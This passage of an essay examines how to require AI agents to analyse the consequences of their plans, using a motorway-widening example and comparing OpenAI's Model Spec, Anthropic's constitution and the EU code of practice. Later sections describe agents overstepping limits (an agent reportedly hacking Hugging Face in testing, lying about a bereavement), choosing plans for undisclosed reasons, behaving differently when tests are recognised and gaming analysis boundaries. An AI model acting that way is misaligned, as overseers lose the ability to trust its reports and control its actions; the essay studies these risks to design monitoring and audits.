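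That is reasonable when the user bears the consequences. But under the 2025 rule, models were also supposed to limit disruption to people other than the user, and a road department shouldn't be able to waive the interests of train passengers. OpenAI's rules against serious harm still apply, though a reduced train timetable probably wouldn't count as serious. A duty meant to protect outsiders therefore needs to be set at a level that the user can't override.

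In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic generally favours cultivating good judgement in its Claude models over giving them clear rules and decision procedures. It asks Claude to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be and how many people it would affect, and to take particular care before destructive actions when working on its own. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that models need to apply broad principles in new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically, but accepts that rules can make a model's actions more predictable.

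A compulsory futures wheel is a decision procedure, so it fits awkwardly with an approach that relies on the agent's judgement. The two can be combined if the rule requires the agent only to write the analysis and lets it judge what to do about the result. Predictability also matters more when an official has to review the plan, because the official can check a list of effects but can't inspect the agent's judgement.

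The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers that sign it to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. A systemic risk is a large-scale danger from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Developers must then use state-of-the-art methods to model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. The code suggests sources of information, such as expert interviews and forecasts of general trends, but lets developers choose the modelling method.

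| Text | Who has to act | What they examine | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model | Side effects of its actions | Agreed scope, backups, dry runs |
| Anthropic's constitution | The model | Possible harm from its actions | Judgement |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Large-scale dangers of the whole model | Scenarios and risk modelling |

None of these texts appears to name a futures wheel, a causal loop diagram or any of the other techniques. A developer could also follow the EU code carefully without anyone examining what a particular agent plans to do to a particular city. The models' duties do cover individual plans, but they are training goals, not laws, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges current models don't yet fully meet them. A requirement would therefore need to make a person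 or company answerable for a missing or careless analysis.

### What a requirement could contain

A requirement could combine the techniques like this:

1. **Trigger.** The agent must analyse a plan if it includes a step that nobody can cheaply reverse, affects many people who haven't agreed to it, or costs more than a set amount.
2. **Boundary.** The agent states which places, groups and years the analysis covers, and lists what it left out and why.
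3. **Wheel.** It lists consequences to the third order, with a probability for each link and a forecast of what would happen without the plan.
4. **Loop diagram.** It draws the feedback loops that connect the main effects and marks the delays.
5. **Simulation.** If loops pull in opposite directions and the decision depends on which is stronger, it simulates them under several assumptions.
6. **Indicators.** It names measurements, dates and thresholds at which the plan must stop or change.

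The trigger for requiring an analysis needs the most care. If it is too broad, officials will face so many analyses that they approve them without reading. OpenAI similarly warns that constant permission requests for trivial actions could make users confirm everything out of habit. Suppose an agent proposes 40 plans a day and each takes an official 15 minutes to review. Reviewing all of them would take ten hours, but reviewing only the one in ten that meets the trigger would take one hour.

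Where possible, separate software should decide which plans need analysis, because an agent that decides for itself can avoid the work. Payments, deletions and contracts pass through systems that can count them. The software should also add up related steps, or an agent could stay under a spending limit by splitting one large order into 20 small ones.

### The requirement applied to the motorway

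Widening the motorway easily meets the trigger, since the department can't get its money back once contractors have poured the concrete. The agent might set the boundary at the city and its commuter towns for 20 years after opening, and leave out national effects on fuel prices as too small to matter. Part of its wheel could look like this, with invented probabilities.

| Chain of effects | Probability of each link | Chance of the whole chain |
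|---|---|---|
| Faster trips → train passengers start to drive → train company cuts services | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 36% |
| Faster trips → households move farther out → city schools lose pupils | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 22% |
| Lane closures → drivers use residential streets → residents demand barriers | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 | 40% |

The train company might also cut services for unrelated reasons. If that has a 10% chance and is independent of the road, the total chance of cuts with the plan is

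1 − (1 − 0.36) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.424, or about 42%.

The plan therefore adds about 32 percentage points.

The loop diagram would include the driver loop and the train loop from earlier. These loops affect how quickly the road fills up and how bad the congestion becomes, so the agent has to simulate them. It doesn't need a simulation for the residential streets, where it can get the answer from a traffic count within weeks.

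The earlier motorway model shows how a simulation can supply a threshold. Each row gives the share of the road's capacity in use.

| Assumption | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic fills all the new space quickly | 82% | 95% |
| Traffic fills all the new space slowly | 75% | 88% |
| Traffic fills half the new space | 74% | 81% |

A threshold of 78% after three years would identify a road that is filling quickly, but would miss one that is filling slowly. A second check after ten years, with a threshold of 85%, would catch that too. The agent could then propose these indicators:

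| When | What the department measures | What stops or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Before it signs the contract | How many passengers the train company can lose before it cuts services | No signature if the expected loss is larger |
| Six months into building | Morning traffic on residential streets | No further lane closures if traffic is up by more than 20% |
| Three years after opening | Share of capacity in use | The new lane goes to buses if the share is above 78% |
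| Ten years after opening | Share of capacity in use | The new lane goes to buses if the share is above 85% |

The first indicator is the most valuable because the department can still cancel the whole scheme at that point. The later ones are useful only if the design keeps the bus lane possible and someone other than the agent is responsible for measuring them, since the department may have replaced the agent by then.

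*From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) argues that AI should support policymakers' judgement, not replace it, and that monitoring should continue as conditions change. The department should therefore approve the thresholds itself. The paper also warns that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. If the department announced a 42% chance of train cuts, some commuters might buy cars before the company had decided anything. Talking to the company first would reduce this risk and probably improve the forecast.

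### Estimating how many effects the analysis missed

An official who receives a list of effects can't tell from the list how many are missing. A second analysis allows a rough estimate, by a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the agent lists 20 effects, an independent analyst lists 15, and ten appear on both lists. The analyst found ten of the agent's 20 effects, or half. If the analyst's list is an equally good sample of all the effects, its 15 entries are about half of the total. The estimated total is then

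20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the two lists contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different effects, so about five are still missing.

With such small numbers, the estimate has a standard error of about 3.4, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 36. The estimate also depends on which entries count as the same effect. If a generous reader matched 12 pairs instead of ten, the estimated total would fall to 25, with only two effects missing. The method treats every entry as real, so an invented effect raises the estimate if it appears on only one list, and makes the lists look more complete than they are if it appears on both.

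The largest problem arises when the department runs two copies of one model, because they have the same training and tend to overlook the same things. In the extreme case, they would write identical lists of 20, and the formula would give 20 × 20 / 20 = 20, which suggests that nothing is missing.

A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose a plan has 30 effects, and the model can recognise 20 of them but never thinks of the other ten. One copy finds 16 of the 20, and the other finds 15. If chance alone decides which ones each copy finds, they share 12. The estimated total is

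16 × 15 / 12 = 20.

The analysis would be 63% complete, but the official would conclude that it was 95% complete because the copies have found 19 effects between them.

This can be written more generally. Let N be the true number of effects, and p₁ and p₂ the chances that the first and second analysis catch a particular effect. With long lists, the estimate comes to about

N × (average p₁) × (average p₂) / (average of p₁ × p₂).

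If the same effects are easy or hard to find in both analyses, the bottom of the fraction is larger than the top, and the estimate is too low. Fröhling and colleagues' futures wheels suggest this happens in practice. New risks had almost stopped appearing after about 20 runs with the same model, yet the human specialists still added 19.

Using another company's model should help, but companies train their models on much of the same text. The department would do better to include people with different information, such as the train company's managers and local head teachers. It could also have the second analyst work backwards from bad outcomes instead of forwards from the plan. Even then, the official should treat the estimate as a minimum because, although a large gap between the lists is good evidence that effects are missing, a small gap is only weak evidence that the lists are complete.

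### Empty forms and convenient boundaries

Compulsory analyses of human plans often became cautious paperwork, which an AI can produce in seconds. The probabilities and dated indicators make it harder for the AI to be vague, but it could still fill them in carelessly, so somebody has to check whether its analyses find real effects.

One way to test the agent's analysis is to give it plans with known outcomes. An independent team could produce these in a simulated town, much as Lee and colleagues did with Freeciv, and slip them in among the agent's normal work. A few tests would not be enough. An agent that overlooks a serious effect in one plan out of five would still pass all of ten tests 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), but all of 20 only about 1% of the time.

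The agent might recognise a test and take more care than usual. OpenAI has a root-level rule, which thezvi quotes, that its models should treat side effects as real even when a task shows signs of being a simulation or evaluation. Consistent behaviour would make test results more informative, but the rule doesn't guarantee it, so the team should make its test plans as similar to ordinary ones as possible.

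Follow-up audits could compare the agent's forecasts with the outcomes of real plans. Suppose auditors collect 100 effects from different plans, each of which the agent gave a 70% chance. About 70 should happen, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. If only 50 did, the agent would clearly be overconfident, and the department could adjust the agent's forecasts. Auditors can't score the effects of plans that the department cancelled, which will often be the plans with the worst forecasts.

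An agent could also complete every step honestly but use a boundary that happens to favour its plan. The next table gives invented annual benefits for the motorway scheme under three boundaries.

| Boundary | Added gain or loss | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers on the motorway | +$10 million | +$10 million |
| Also train passengers | −$6 million | +$4 million |
| Also residents near the motorway | −$5 million | −$1 million |

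All three totals are correct, but only the last one counts against the road. The agent proposing the plan should therefore not make the final choice of boundary. A reviewer could move the boundary one step outwards and ask for the analysis again. If the recommendation changes, the department knows that its decision depends on whom it counts. An opponent could always propose one more step, so the department should fix the number of steps in advance.

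Wide boundaries make reports longer. A wheel with 155 entries is already hard to review, and an AI could produce thousands. The department could limit the main report to two pages covering the boundary, the indicators and the few effects that would change the decision, while the agent would store the full analysis for auditors. The agent could hide an awkward effect by leaving it out of the main report, so a second reviewer, possibly another AI, should write its own short list of effects from the full analysis and compare it with the agent's.

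### Whether the analysis guides the plan

An agent might choose its plan for one reason and give another in its analysis. Many models reason in text before they answer, but according to OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the company doesn't show users this reasoning, except sometimes as a summary. Even the full text can be misleading. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints to the answer in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose their reasons more often, but an official can't assume that they do.

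The department can avoid relying on the agent's account of its own thinking. It can check a prediction that residential traffic will rise by less than 20% against what happens, however the agent reached it. The department can also change one fact to test whether the analysis affects the agent's decisions. For example, it could tell a copy of the agent that the train company has signed a contract to keep all its services for 20 years. If train cuts were the main argument for delaying the road, the copy should now recommend going ahead sooner. If it gives the same recommendation with a new justification, the analysis probably didn't produce the recommendation.

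This test can show that an analysis has no effect on the plan, but passing it once doesn't show that the agent is honest. An agent trying to deceive the department could learn to respond to obvious changes. An honest agent could also ignore or misread a sound analysis, as the agents in Qian and colleagues' experiments often did with an accurate simulator. The department should therefore check that the final plan contains the safeguards recommended in the analysis.

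### Many agents, and actions nobody planned

Some effects can't be seen in any individual plan. In the Braess example, suppose each of the 4,000 drivers has an AI assistant that picks the route. When 3,999 drivers are using the shortcut, the last one can save five minutes by joining them. That driver's choice delays each of the others by 0.6 seconds, too little to set off any sensible trigger, but the delays add up to about 40 minutes. Together, the 4,000 choices lengthen everyone's trip by 15 minutes, or 1,000 hours in total each morning.

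An assistant could simulate what would happen if every assistant in its position made the same choice. But it may not know how many others there are, and if it alone avoids a shortcut that the others take, its driver just loses time. It is better to assign the analysis to someone who can see all the choices. The company that runs the assistants could analyse their combined effect, and a city could keep a register of large plans by AI agents and check it for overlaps.

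The OpenAI paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* takes this wider view when it discusses the indirect impacts of AI agents, including races between organisations to adopt them. No agent's plan would include such a race. The EU code is also better suited to finding these effects than a rule for individual plans, because it requires developers to examine a whole model. However, it concentrates on extreme dangers rather than effects such as traffic.

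A more serious objection is that an agent may take harmful actions that were never in its plan. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents as filling in details on their own while controlling side effects in the real world, so even a well-behaved agent will do many things that its plan doesn't mention. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example from the new Spec. A user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family, but an analysis of the original plan, which was to contact the airline, would not have included that lie.

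In a more serious case, an autonomous OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. CNA cites this as an example of how advanced models can break rules or bypass safeguards while pursuing the goals they were given. Analysing the consequences of the agent's assigned task would probably not have revealed the attack, because the task did not include hacking another company.

A written analysis cannot prevent this by itself. An agent also needs limited permissions, and other software has to monitor its actions. The analysis can make that monitoring more precise by giving the software a list of expected actions to compare with the real ones. If the road agent was approved to buy concrete but started logging in to the train company's computers, the software could block it and require a new plan. thezvi reports that under OpenAI's revised Spec, models must also not get around restrictions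 by delegating or acting indirectly. Software should enforce this too, by applying the first agent's limits to any agent it recruits.

### Penalising side effects directly

AI researchers have also tried to build caution into an agent's goals, so that it avoids side effects without having to list them. In two well-known proposals, an agent that learns from rewards loses some of its reward when its actions change its environment too much.

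Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The agent loses reward if its action makes some situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing:

penalty = (1/n) × Σ max(0, R₀(s) − R₁(s))

Here n is the number of possible situations, and the sum is over all situations s. R₀(s) measures how easily the agent can reach s after doing nothing, and R₁(s) measures how easily it can reach s after taking the action.

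Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching an exit, and the short route involves pushing a box permanently into a corner. Before the push, the robot can reach all 20 arrangements of the room; afterwards, it can reach only 12. If R is 1 for a reachable arrangement and 0 for any other, the penalty is 8/20 = 0.4. With a weight of 2, the short route scores 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. A longer route around the box loses 0.1 points for the extra time and scores 0.9, so the robot leaves the box alone.

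Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli described in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), looks at goals instead of situations. The agent receives a set of extra goals, which can be random, and estimates how well it could achieve each one. A simple version of the adjusted reward is

reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

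where Qᵢ measures how well the agent could achieve goal i afterwards, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the values for three goals change from 8 to 5, from 4 to 6 and from 7 to 6. The average change is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. With λ at 1.5, an action that earns 4 points is worth only 1. The penalty includes the second goal, which became easier to achieve, because the researchers also wanted to discourage agents from gaining power. Relative reachability counts only losses.

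Both methods avoided various kinds of damage in small grid worlds. Turner and colleagues later used attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a larger game with moving patterns that an agent can easily destroy. The method reduced side effects there with only one random extra goal. These results are encouraging because nobody had to tell the agent which objects mattered, whereas a futures wheel includes only the consequences its makers think of.

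The advantage is smaller for plans like the motorway. To calculate either penalty, the agent has to predict what will still be possible after it acts. If its model of the city leaves out the train company, the penalty for losing the trains is zero, and the loss would be missing from its wheel too. The agent would also need to look years ahead, since households and companies react slowly. Nearly all the effects of a new road are lasting, including the benefits, so a high λ would stop the scheme altogether, while a low one might allow the damage.

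A penalty also gives an official a number without an explanation. The road department can negotiate with the train company about the timetable, but not about a score of 2. The department could still use the comparison behind both methods by having the agent list, in its written analysis, the options the city would lose by taking each irreversible step but could keep by waiting. For instance, building over a disused railway line would rule out reopening it.
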